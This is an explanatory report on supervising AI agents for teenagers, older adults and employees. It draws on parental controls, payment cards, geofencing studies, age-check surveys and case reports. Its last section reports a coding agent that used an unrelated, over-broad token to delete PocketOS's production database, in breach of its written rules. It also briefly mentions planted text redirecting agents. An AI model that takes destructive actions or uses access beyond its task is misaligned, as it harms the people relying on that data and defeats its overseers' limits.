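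Many companies monitor OAuth grants to see which outside apps can access their data. Columbus points out that this isn't enough, because an agent can also use an API key, a secret string that a service issues so that other software can connect to it. The company also has to check which keys its services have issued and what those services' logs record. It can then set limits at the service, much as Rosa's bank could refuse payments to new recipients from any agent. A parent has the same problem but fewer remedies, because Ben's switches affect only ChatGPT and he doesn't run the services that another agent might use.

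### Adults who need support

Ana can't use Ben's controls because OpenAI restricts them to teenagers and their parents or guardians, and removes them once it identifies the user as an adult. For adults, it offers Trusted Contact, an optional feature that would let Rosa choose one person for ChatGPT to notify about a serious concern involving suicide. If Rosa chose Ana, Ana still couldn't control any settings and wouldn't be notified about a payment to a fraudster.

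Muse has no such role for Ana either. Meta writes that "each person stays in control of their Muse", which suits most adults but leaves a family in Rosa's position with two workarounds. Ana could sign in as Rosa, with all the problems of a shared password. Or she could open her own Muse account and connect it to Rosa's email and shops. Ana would then receive the approval requests and the record of actions, and she could set narrow permissions for each service. But Rosa could not see what the agent was doing in her name, or stop it, unless Ana gave her a way to do so.

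Restricted payment cards offer more protection because they limit the money instead of the agent. True Link, an American company, sells a prepaid card that lets a relative or professional cap spending and block particular shops or types of shop. If Ana gave the agent only such a card, loaded with $120 a week, a mistake or fraud using the card could cost no more than its balance. The limits would apply to any agent, and also to Rosa if she used the card in a shop herself.

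The card also has gaps. Like Rosa's bank, its issuer normally can't see which items are bought, so gift cards from the supermarket would go through. The card doesn't restrict Rosa's other accounts. It may also work poorly with the way agents pay. Muse can pay with single-use cards from a wallet run by the payment company Stripe. If Rosa's restricted card funded that wallet, its issuer might receive the wallet's name instead of the shop's. A rule about types of shop could then fail or block every purchase. Ana would need to test this with a small purchase before relying on the card.

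| Arrangement | Who sets the limits | Can that person limit one purchase? | Can the agent's user end the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental controls | A linked parent | No | Yes, and the parent is told |
| Muse or Dots on a personal plan | The adult user | Yes | Yes |
| Agent on a company account | The employer | Depends on the product | No, but she can stop using it |
| Trusted Contact | Nobody, because the contact only receives alerts | No | Yes |
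| Restricted payment card | The relative or professional who manages it | Yes, by shop or amount | Usually not, but she can pay another way |

No agent in the table lets one adult set detailed limits for another that both can see, which is what Ana and Rosa need. A provider could build most of this by combining Muse's permissions with a linked account like Ben's. It would be harder to decide whether Rosa could unlink the accounts alone. If she could, a fraudster might talk her into it, and if she couldn't, the provider would have to check that Ana was entitled to stop her.

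### When the control tool is the weak point

A tool that supervises someone needs access to their data, so it can expose that data to others. Older parental-control apps have often done so. Feal, Calciati and colleagues (2020), in *Angel or Devil?*, examined 46 Android apps with a combined 20 million installs. They found that 72% shared data with third parties that their privacy policies didn't mention, including advertising and analytics companies. About a third collected and sent personal information without appropriate consent, and 11% transmitted personal data without encryption. Apps that public safety centres recommended had these problems too.

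Ali, Elgharabawy and colleagues (2020), in *Betrayed by the Guardian*, examined a wider range of products, including network devices, Windows programs, browser extensions and phone apps. Some had flaws that could leak a family's private information or let an attacker take full control of the tool and use it to watch the child.

Both audits are six years old and predate consumer AI agents, and the companies may have since fixed the flaws or withdrawn the products. But a supervision tool for an agent could hold more than those apps did, including message contents, purchase records and the power to approve payments. A breach would reveal less if the tool stored only what the guardian needs, such as whether a payment stayed within its limit. OpenAI's refusal to show parents transcripts also limits exposure, since an attacker who takes over Ben's account can't use the parental controls to read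 Maya's conversations.

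## Field evidence from geofencing

A geofence is a boundary on a map that triggers an alert or a restriction when a device crosses it. Families and drone makers used geofences for years before consumer AI agents existed. Their experience shows what happens when a limit depends on an imperfect measurement, and when the company enforcing it changes its policy.

### How a geofence works

A geofence needs an estimate of the device's location, a boundary, a rule about crossing that boundary, and a device or server that applies the rule. On phones the boundary is usually a circle. According to Android Developers' *Create and monitor geofences*, an app supplies a latitude, longitude and radius, and can be set to react when the phone enters the circle, leaves it or stays inside for a set time. *A passive positioning alarm used by persons with dementia and their spouses* describes a simpler version.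 Before each walk, the spouse pressed a large red button, which created a fence with a radius of 500 metres. If the person with dementia crossed it, the spouse received a text message with a map.

Suppose Ana draws a 200-metre circle around her mother's house, and Rosa takes her phone to a neighbour's, 180 metres from the centre. She is 20 metres inside the fence. If the outward error in the phone's position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 metres, the chance that one reading puts her outside is:

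P(error > 20 m) = P(Z > 20/15) ≈ 0.09

About 9% of readings are therefore wrong in the way that matters. If the phone takes 12 readings during the visit and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.09)¹² ≈ 0.68

Real errors are correlated, because readings taken close together share satellites and atmospheric conditions. In an experiment in *Why GPS makes distances bigger than they are* (2015), a pedestrian carried a cheap receiver around a marked square 25 times. Errors a few seconds apart were very similar. The similarity fell sharply over about two and a half minutes, then declined slowly and levelled out at about 40 minutes. If all 12 of Rosa's readings had the same error, the chance of a false alarm would be 9%, so the true figure is between 9% and 68%. But correlation also makes false alarms harder to correct, since a second reading a few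 seconds later will probably be wrong too.

Ana could widen the circle to 225 metres, which cuts the chance of a false alarm over 12 independent readings to under 2%. But if a main road is 210 metres from the house, Rosa will reach it before the alarm sounds. The app could instead wait five minutes before alerting Ana, to see whether Rosa comes back inside, but at 4 km/h Rosa can walk about 330 metres in that time.

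Phones also delay alerts. According to Android Developers, an alert usually takes less than two minutes but can take up to six if the phone has been still for a long time. The site recommends a radius of at least 100 to 150 metres, because Wi-Fi positioning is usually accurate to 20 to 50 metres, and without Wi-Fi the error can reach several kilometres. Android also loses an app's geofences when the phone restarts, so the app has to register them again. If it didn't, Ana would receive no alerts and might assume that her mother was staying close to home.

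### Location tracking for people with dementia

*The use of global positional satellite location in dementia* (Milne, van der Pol and colleagues, 2014) followed 12 people in Scotland who had received GPS devices from social services, along with their caregivers. Only six pairs set a geofence, with limits from 500 metres to about 8 kilometres from home. Several others decided against one because ordinary outings would set it off. An 8-kilometre fence gives few false alarms, but it covers most of a city, so a person can get lost inside it without setting off an alert.

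Five minutes after one woman left the house, the call centre rang to report that her husband had crossed his boundary. The operator's map showed him in the ocean, and she had to turn back to check on him. Call-centre records for three people showed 0, 18 and 64 crossings, although the paper gives a maximum of 168 elsewhere. Of the 64 crossings, 48 came in a single month, when the man's dementia was getting markedly worse. A rising number of crossings may therefore be more informative than any one alarm. Police once had to help find the same man after his device's battery failed.

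Caregivers in Scotland estimated from memory that a typical search took 40 minutes with GPS, compared with almost five hours before. A single 19-hour search accounts for much of the earlier average.

A larger study gives less reason for optimism about search times. Wong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Using Crowdsourcing Internet of Things Technology to Reduce Caregiver Worry*, gave Bluetooth tags to people with dementia in Hong Kong and collected reports from 1,034 caregivers. The tags had no geofence. When a caregiver reported someone missing, the phones of nearby volunteers could detect the tag and send its location. Searchers found 33% of the missing people within an hour in the 51 cases where caregivers used the tag, and 39% in the 92 cases where they didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance. Caregivers who used tags were more worried about their relatives getting lost,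 so they may have had harder searches. Only 44% of caregivers were satisfied with the tag's accuracy, which depended on how many volunteers were nearby.

There is better evidence that tracking helps people keep going out. *Persons with Dementia and Their Caregivers Using GPS* (Øderud, Landmark and colleagues, 2015) studied 208 people in 19 Norwegian municipalities. Some families said that without the device, they would have stopped their relative from walking alone. One man continued his walks until he went to a nursing home for rehabilitation, where the staff had not learned to use his GPS and kept him indoors. He later said, "I have been to prison." The study had no control group, and people who refused a device did not receive one, so its participants were probably more favourable to tracking than average.

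Reviews likewise suggest that families like location-tracking devices, but it remains uncertain how much safer the devices make anyone. *Feasibility and effects of using location‐tracking devices to individuals living with dementia* (Kim, Hwang and Hwang, 2025) included ten studies and concluded that the devices increased independence and reduced caregivers' worry. But *Telecaregiving for Dementia* found only three tracking studies that used validated measures of outcomes such as caregivers' stress or quality of life, and none showed a statistically significant effect. A police officer told Milne and colleagues that knowing where a person is doesn't reveal what danger she is in.

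### Consent to being tracked

In both the Scottish and the Norwegian studies, caregivers could consent on behalf of people who could no longer consent themselves. Øderud and colleagues report few refusals. But in the interviews for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, many people with dementia and family caregivers rejected permanent tracking, and some people with dementia would have accepted less safety to keep their privacy. One man expected that anyone who went to a forbidden lake would be reproached afterwards. A geofence can therefore restrict people who are free to cross it, because they know their family will find out.

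Strobl, Sakowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia*, asked 17 members of the German public to draw up recommendations over 16 hours of online meetings. The group wanted tracking to be voluntary and suggested that people record their wishes in an advance directive. If someone can no longer consent and is a danger to herself and others, a court could authorise it. The participants could not agree on how precise the location should be, with some wanting 100 metres, some 10, and some as much precision as possible. They also left open what should happen if Rosa agreed to tracking in writing five years ago but now objects whenever Ana hands her the device. The same conflict could arise over limits on her AI agent.

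### From blocked flights to warnings

DJI, the leading maker of small drones, used geofences to stop flights into restricted areas instead of just reporting them. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of these areas, warned the pilot, and by default would not enter (Fortune, 2015). Users with verified accounts could unlock some of the areas themselves.

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing the geofencing blocks on its drones in the United States with warnings. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* lists airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires among the places affected. Flying there without permission remains illegal, but the drones no longer prevent it.

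DJI (2025) explained that it introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few rules for drones. Since then, aviation authorities have published their own maps and made operators responsible for where they fly. Remote ID, which helps authorities identify drones in the air, has also made it easier to catch offenders. DJI therefore wanted to show pilots the official map and leave the decision to them.

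Some people suspected that DJI removed its geofences in retaliation for the US government's threat to ban its products. DJI denied this, according to AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* says it is unclear whether US import restrictions played a part. DJI had started making the same change in Europe a year earlier, which supports its account. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) questions whether pilots will follow the rules unaided, because an unauthorised DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft at about the time of the change. One collision can't establish how many flights the old system prevented. Counts of illegal flights before and after the change would be much better evidence.

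DJI's reasoning depends on someone being able to hold the operator responsible afterwards. That makes sense for an employee who ignores a company's warning about an agent, but much less for Rosa, who may not remember the warning, or for a 15-year-old. The change also shows how easily a provider can remove a limit it controls. DJI needed only a software update, and an agent's provider could turn a block into a warning in the same way. A limit at Rosa's bank would still apply after such an update.

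### Robotaxis for teenagers

A robotaxi company can enforce location limits more strictly than a phone app can, because it controls both the booking and the car. Waymo launched accounts for teenagers in Phoenix in July 2025, and Quartz reports that they covered 315 square miles of the metropolitan area. Waymo now offers them in eight metropolitan areas to riders aged 13 to 17 whose accounts are linked to a guardian's.

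The car won't take Maya outside the service area. Waymo sets that boundary, and its description of teen accounts mentions no way for her father, Ben, to restrict destinations within it. He receives receipts, and he can follow a ride in progress if Maya chooses to share it. He can't limit her spending with a prepaid card, because the service doesn't accept them.

Parents can undermine the company's limits too. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* quotes a California mother whose 14-year-old daughter took a robotaxi alone about once a week, although Waymo did not allow this there. The mother saw the rides as giving them both freedom, and withheld her name because she feared losing her Waymo account. Her case doesn't show how many families do the same, but it shows that a rule may fail because the guardian considers it too strict.

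The company can also intervene during a ride. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes a case in which two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from a car. Waymo disabled the car and alerted the police. This was much more effective than notifying a parent, but a company can do this only if it has some way to learn what passengers are doing.

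### What location means for an agent in a data centre

An agent's own position is rarely of any interest to a guardian. The model may run in a data centre hundreds of miles from the user, and a website that estimates a visitor's location from her internet address may find the data centre instead of Rosa. A family that wants to limit an agent by place could mean any of these rules:

| Rule | Signal | Who could falsify it | Where it can be checked |
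|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | The position her phone reports | Someone who controls the phone | On the phone, and by the program that checks the agent's actions |
| Where an action takes effect | The delivery address or destination in the order | A manipulated agent, or someone who changes the order later | By the agent's checker, and by the shop or ride company |
| Which sites or merchants the agent may reach | The web address, or the merchant's name in a payment request | A dishonest site or seller | Where the agent's requests leave the data centre, and by the card issuer |

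Suppose Ben allows Maya's agent to buy things only while she is at home. This rule has all the errors and delays of a phone geofence, which locates the phone, not Maya. The phone should send its position directly to the checker, because if the model passed it on, planted text could cause the model to report falsely that she was at home. The checker also needs a fresh reading at the moment of purchase, since an agent may keep working for hours after she leaves. But it doesn't need a record of her movements. The phone could send only "at home" or "not at home", which would make the argument over 10 or 100 metres much less important.

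Ana's rule that groceries may go only to Rosa's house limits where an action takes effect, and it works wherever Rosa is when she asks for them. The order contains the address, so a checker can compare it with the approved one before the agent sends the order, and the supermarket can check it again. If planted text made the agent enter a stranger's address, either check would catch it. If somebody changed the address with the supermarket afterwards, only the supermarket or its courier could still enforce the rule.

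Ben could write a similar rule that lets the agent book rides only to school, home or the library. Maya could still book a ride elsewhere herself unless the ride company applied the rule to every booking on her account. The company would have to allow drop-offs a short distance from these places, because Waymo notes that riders may need to walk a few minutes to their destination. The rule would also not control where she went after getting out.

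The closest software equivalent to a geofence is a list of permitted sites, which ChatGPT's parental controls don't offer. The agent's provider can enforce the list without relying on the user's phone. A web address either matches the list or doesn't, so there is no measurement error, and a program that compares the whole address won't mistake a lookalike shop for the real one. But if Ben approves a large marketplace, he approves every seller on it and any text that strangers have posted there. A card issuer can also check merchants, but it may see only the marketplace's name.

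These rules also give a dishonest guardian different kinds of power. With a rule about Rosa's location, Ana could track her mother all day. With a rule about addresses, she could find out where her mother sends presents, and with a site list she could block a lawyer's website. The approved payees and the delivery address are enough for Rosa's bills and groceries, so Ana doesn't need to know where her mother is.

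## Surveys of children and employees who get around restrictions

A list of approved shops for Maya's agent restricts her only while she uses that agent. At 15, she could sign up with another company or claim to be older. The best figures on how often children do this come from social media, where governments have recently made companies check ages. Surveys of employees similarly measure how often they use AI tools that their employers haven't approved.

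### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, large platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the rule began and again about three months after (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share of children with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. This use isn't always evasion, because the rule covers accounts and anybody can watch YouTube without one.

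Of every 100 children, about 37 had an account both before and after the rule began, and 13 had one before but not after. Ten of those 13 still used a restricted platform without their own account, so only about three in 100 went from having an account to not using the platforms at all in the four weeks before the second survey.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 16 over much the same period. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over.

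The researchers compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16 to isolate the rule's effect. They estimated a difference in daily use of about five percentage points. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to the cut-off, so the confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The result is therefore consistent with the rule being useless or very effective. The sample also came mostly from one state, New South Wales.

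### What parents know

Parents reported a much larger drop in account ownership than children did. For *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), eSafety asked 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 about the weeks before and after the rule began. They reported that account ownership had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the parents' survey included younger children and relied on memory for the earlier figure. Some parents may also have been embarrassed to admit that their child still had an account.

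Other parents probably didn't know their children were using social media. Among children in the paired survey who had used it in the past four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. eSafety suggests that children may have become more secretive, or that parents may have assumed the law had worked. If Maya's father, Ben, trusts a limit that doesn't work, he may watch less closely than he would with no limit.

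Both surveys also asked why children still had accounts, and people could give several reasons:

| Reason | Children who still had an account (357) | Parents whose child still had one (255) |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% | 66.8% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | Not offered as an answer |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% | 23.7% |
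| The child got past the check by some other method | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | 7.6% |

In both groups, the most common reason didn't involve a trick. Parents were about twice as likely as children to choose "some other method", perhaps because the parents' survey didn't offer the answer about the listed age.

### How reliable the age checks are

An age check can fail because it gives the wrong answer or because the platform never uses it. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) reports a survey by Pureprofile, a commercial data company, in which 31% of children had had their face scanned. Close to half of those said they had passed as older than 16. Out of 100 children, the scans would have let about 15 through and caught about 16, and 69 would not have been scanned. A perfectly accurate scan would have caught 31 if platforms had used it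 equally rarely.

The 18.2% in the table leaves out children who lost their accounts after an accurate check, so it isn't an error rate. eSafety also criticised platforms for inviting children to attempt an age check even after they had given an age under 16, which meant an inaccurate check could override a truthful answer.

The AVP Association argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms barely used age checks, so nobody has properly tested the rule. The association represents companies that provide these checks and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the regulator's figures support it. The figures are therefore little guide to what a well-enforced age limit would achieve, though they do show what can happen when the company that has to enforce a limit also wants to keep its users.

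Britain's Online Safety Act also requires age checks. The charity Internet Matters (2026) found that 32% of children had bypassed a check and 46% thought bypassing one was easy. Particle.news' *UK Kids Are Evading Online Age Checks With Simple Tricks, Report Finds* reports that the survey covered 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, and asked about the previous two months. About 26% of the parents had allowed a workaround; 17% had helped and 9% had knowingly ignored it.

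Some of these parents may have had good reasons. The checks cover games and social media as well as pornography, according to The Independent's *How children are tricking websites into believing they’re adults* (2026), and a parent might reasonably judge a particular game suitable for her son. The 32% therefore doesn't measure how many children reached something harmful. The AVP Association, an industry body, adds in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the most common method, which 13% of children reported, was giving a false date of birth. It doesn't count this as a failure of age-checking technology. That is a fair defence of the technology, but these children still got past the checks.

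### Home internet filters

Even a limit that stays in place may not prevent the harm it targets. *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash, 2017) used interviews with 1,030 British children aged 12 to 15 and their caregivers. The caregivers reported whether they used a filter at home, and the children described recent bad experiences online. Przybylski and Nash had expected filters to shield children from such experiences, but found convincing evidence that they did not.

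Their next paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), looked at a narrower harm that filters should be better at preventing. Among more than 18,000 young Europeans, filtering explained less than half of one percent of the variation in who had seen sexual material. Przybylski and Nash estimated that between 17 and 77 households would need to use a filter to keep one young person from seeing it, a reduction in risk of 1.3 to 5.9 percentage points. In a second study of about 1,000 British adolescents, they registered their analysis in advance and found no significant protective effect.

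The main objection is that nobody assigned the filters at random. Parents may install one because their child has already come across something upsetting or tends to take risks. Children in filtered homes would then start at higher risk, and a filter that worked could appear to do nothing. Children may also hide what they have seen, particularly if they had to get past a filter to see it. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they would be unlikely to hide a large benefit completely in samples this large. Przybylski and Nash called for randomised trials.

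A filter on the home connection also doesn't cover a phone on a mobile network or a friend's laptop. The results are therefore a poor guide to a payment limit, which applies wherever the account is used. They are more relevant to the switches Ben has in ChatGPT, which don't affect other apps.

### How teenagers react to being restricted

Children who review parental-control apps mostly dislike them. Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018), in *Safety vs. Surveillance*, analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers had posted on Google Play for 37 such apps. Of these, 76% gave the app one star, and children's ratings were significantly lower than parents'. The children found the apps too restrictive and invasive, and felt that the apps had damaged their relationships with their parents. People with complaints are more likely to write reviews, so the 76% doesn't describe children in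 general. The complaints are still useful to designers, because a child who resents an app has a reason to look for a way around it.

Research that Driscoll and colleagues review suggests that relying too heavily on restrictions can slow children's development of self-control, leaving them less prepared for risks when they get older. A parent could reduce this problem by loosening limits in stages. For example, Ben might start with a $20 weekly allowance for Maya's agent, discuss its purchases with her each month, and raise the amount as she showed good judgment.

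Supervision also misses some of what matters to teenagers. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums. All the posts were about young people's use of AI companions, which are chatbots used for friendship, emotional support or role-play.

| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
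|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice, as a use | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% |

The researchers attribute the differences to what parents can notice. Parents can see hours of use at night without reading the chat, and sexual messages stand out in a log, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. Parents mostly described restricting use (39%) or supervising it (37%), and only 3% described using the chatbot with their child.

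The posts came from unrelated people, so they can't show what any particular parent missed. Parents may also post mainly when they find something shocking, which would inflate the figure for sexual content. A language model did most of the sorting, but it agreed fairly well with human coders. Even so, the emotional-support figures suggest that a parent who cuts off a chatbot may not know what his child is losing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports accounts of grief and distress after changes or interruptions to companion services, among 3,930 Reddit posts that a model had classed as relevant to teenagers. People had these feelings even when they knew the companion was artificial. If Ben wanted to block such a service, it would be kinder to ask Maya how she used it and give her some warning.

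Restrictions can also affect children less than they fear. Before Australia's rule began, 43.8% of the children in the paired survey expected it to affect them badly. Three months later, 19.9% said it had, and 65.4% reported no effect. Most had kept their accounts, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would have coped without those accounts.

### Unapproved AI at work

Employees break rules about AI at least as often as children get past age checks, although the surveys of the two groups measure different things. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nearly half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. The University of Melbourne led the study with funding from KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI.

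Microsoft paid for a narrower survey on the use of consumer AI tools that employers had not approved. The polling company Censuswide surveyed about 2,000 British employees in October 2025, and found that 71% had used such a tool at work and 51% did so every week. Asked why, 41% said they were used to the tools from their private lives, and 28% said their employer offered no approved alternative. Microsoft sells AI tools that employers can approve, so it benefits if employers worry about unapproved tools and believe that employees use them for lack of an approved one.

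"Unapproved" can also cover very different behaviour. An employee who pastes a customer list into a free chatbot despite a clear ban is getting around a limit, but it isn't clear that this is true of one who asks it to tidy up a paragraph at a company with no policy.

The costs are harder to establish than the rates. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it. One in five organisations reported a breach involving unapproved AI. Breaches cost about $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI than at those with little or none. But careless companies may have both more unapproved AI and more expensive breaches, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference.

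### Do strict limits drive people to unlimited agents?

If Ben limits Maya's agent too tightly, she may switch to one with no limits, which he can't see at all. The strength of this substitution argument against strict limits depends on how many people switch and how bad the alternative is.

Suppose Maya's present agent, without limits, would make $100 of unwanted purchases a year. Limits would cut this to $20, but an agent from a less careful company would make $180. If p is the chance that the limits cause her to switch, the expected cost with limits is:

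20(1 − p) + 180p = 20 + 160p

This is less than $100 if p is below 0.5, so the limits help unless she is more likely than not to switch. If the alternative is no worse than her present agent without limits, the cost is 20 + 80p, which is below $100 for any p less than 1. The substitution argument therefore works only if the alternative is worse than her present agent without limits. It could well be worse, since Maya might lose the protections for teenagers and hide any problems from her father. This calculation leaves out the fact that limits can also block purchases she should be able to make.

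The Australian surveys give the argument mixed support. The share of children using messaging services daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share gaming online daily rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. But eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 23–40% of teenagers, depending on their age group, thought they were spending less time with AI companions, and 8–12% thought they were spending more. The time of year may explain some of these changes, because the first surveys ran towards the end of the school year. Most children also had little need for a substitute, because the platforms had not blocked them.

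The survey of employees supports this better. Microsoft found that 28% of respondents had no approved tool, so a ban without an alternative probably would not have worked well at their companies. But supplying a tool may not be enough either, because many respondents preferred the ones they already used at home.

One reply is that a limit can be worth having even if people can avoid it. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government compares its ban to minimum drinking ages. Some teenagers drink anyway, but a law can still delay or reduce drinking. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to pornography sites in Britain fell by 30–50% after age checks began, even though subscriptions to software that can get around the checks rose sharply, in some cases by more than 1,000%. Some of the missing visits were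 probably made through that software and not counted, and the totals don't separate children from adults. The drop still suggests that age checks can reduce use despite widespread workarounds, if companies actually apply them.

A rule that some children get around may also change what children consider normal. The share of Australian children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Publicity about the law could have caused both changes even if the age checks had no effect.

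The other reply is that an attempt to avoid a limit can alert somebody. For example, Ben gets a notice if Maya unlinks her ChatGPT account. But he gets none if she opens an account elsewhere, and parents in Australia became less aware of their children's social media use after the rule took effect. The design has to keep use visible, since a ban alone may make it less so.

### Why a bank's limit is harder to avoid

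Maya can open any number of accounts with AI companies, many of them free, but she probably has only one bank account, and its limit applies no matter which agent is paying. To spend more, she usually has to persuade someone else to give her money, and that person might refuse or tell her father.

The bank also has less reason to estimate a customer's age, because it normally checks her identity when she opens an account and so already has her date of birth. A platform that estimates age from a face or from conversations has to accept some errors.

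A shop's limit falls somewhere in between. It covers every agent that orders from that shop, but it works only to the extent that other shops would refuse the same order. Maya can easily buy a book elsewhere, but she has few alternatives for a train ticket if one company runs the line. Drinking ages are more like a shop's limit than an app's settings, because the person selling the alcohol has to check.

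Banks and shops can't control actions that cost nothing, such as sending a photograph or telling a chatbot a secret. The nearest equivalent for those actions is a limit at the service that holds the data. However, an employer that stops its staff from exporting a customer list can't stop them from retyping what they are allowed to read.

Parents can get around a bank's limit too. In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of British parents had helped a child past an age check, so some will probably also lend a child their own card when the child's is declined.

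## Case reports: when agents or accounts went beyond what was intended

In the early years of Apple's App Store, parents who typed a password to approve one purchase often unknowingly allowed their children to make others with the card attached to the account. AI agents have since caused losses in a similar way, by using authority that someone had granted without realising how far it went.

### Fifteen minutes after the password

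After a parent entered a password on an Apple device, the App Store accepted further purchases for 15 minutes without asking for the password again. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, alleged that Apple did not tell parents about this. Children's games sold virtual items and currency for 99 cents to $99.99 each, and a child could buy any number of them in that time.

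One parent found about $2,600 in charges on a credit card, equal to 26 purchases at the top price, after a child had played a game called Tap Pet Hotel, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Apple Settles Federal Complaint Over Children's Apps*. Another woman's niece spent $113.46 in a penguin-racing game during a 15-minute window, although she didn't know her aunt's password.

These adults had authority to charge the card but meant to make only one purchase. Apple enforced a time limit but did not limit the number of purchases or the total spent. An agent can place orders much faster than a child can tap a screen, so a time limit alone would protect Rosa even less. MiniScope's option to approve a permission for a whole session has the same weakness unless the session also has a spending cap.

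Apple's chief executive defended the company in a memo quoted in iClarified's *Apple Settles With Federal Trade Commission Regarding App Store In-App Purchases*. He wrote that the 15-minute window dated from the store's launch in 2008 and was meant to make the store easy to use. Since 2009, parents could also disable in-app purchases with a single switch, but a parent who thought each password approved one purchase had little reason to look for that switch.

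One FTC commissioner, Joshua Wright, opposed the settlement. He argued that the window's convenience for most customers far outweighed the harm to a tiny percentage of them, Games and Learning reports. He may be right about the window, but his argument is a weaker answer to the complaint about disclosure, because Apple could have kept the window and explained it on the password screen.

The 2014 settlement required Apple to refund at least $32.5 million and to obtain customers' express, informed consent before charging them, according to the FTC. Google settled a similar case that year for at least $19 million in refunds. Amazon fought its case and lost in 2016, and the next year its customers could begin claiming refunds on more than $70 million of charges.

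Families therefore bore the loss at first, and the companies later refunded at least some of it. Refunds were practical because the company that took each payment had a record of it and could contact the customer. If Rosa's agent bought the wrong thing, the agent's provider, the shop and the card issuer would each have only part of the record, and each could blame another.

### PocketOS's production database

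PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live data its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described how it happened:

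1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential.
2. It looked for another credential and found a token in a file unrelated to its task.
3. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its data. But the token permitted every operation that Railway's programming interface offered, including deletion.
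4. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared too. The newest other backup was three months old.

Railway offered no way to restrict a token to domains only, so this one gave the agent ambient authority over everything PocketOS kept there. Crane writes that Railway's screen for creating tokens gave no warning of how much they allowed, and that he would never have stored this one if he had known.

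PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, which Crane says it ignored. In the explanation it wrote afterwards, the agent quoted a rule that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, though a careful employee would have understood that it applied. A limit on the token would have blocked the deletion however the agent read the rule.

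The agent's explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is better evidence that the model could still quote its instructions than of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is correct. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems, but they did not stop this command.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab adds in Railway's account that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same request through the interface the agent used had no such period. The protection depended on how the request was sent. Similarly, if Ben turns off the browser in ChatGPT but leaves its apps connected, his restriction covers the browser but not the apps.

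Some people put more of the blame on PocketOS. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what Railway would change. One user replied that customers would be fine if they didn't leave such a key in a random file, though the thread also includes a request for keys with narrower permissions. Storing the key more securely would have prevented the deletion, but people are unlikely to guard a key closely if they believe it can only edit domain names.

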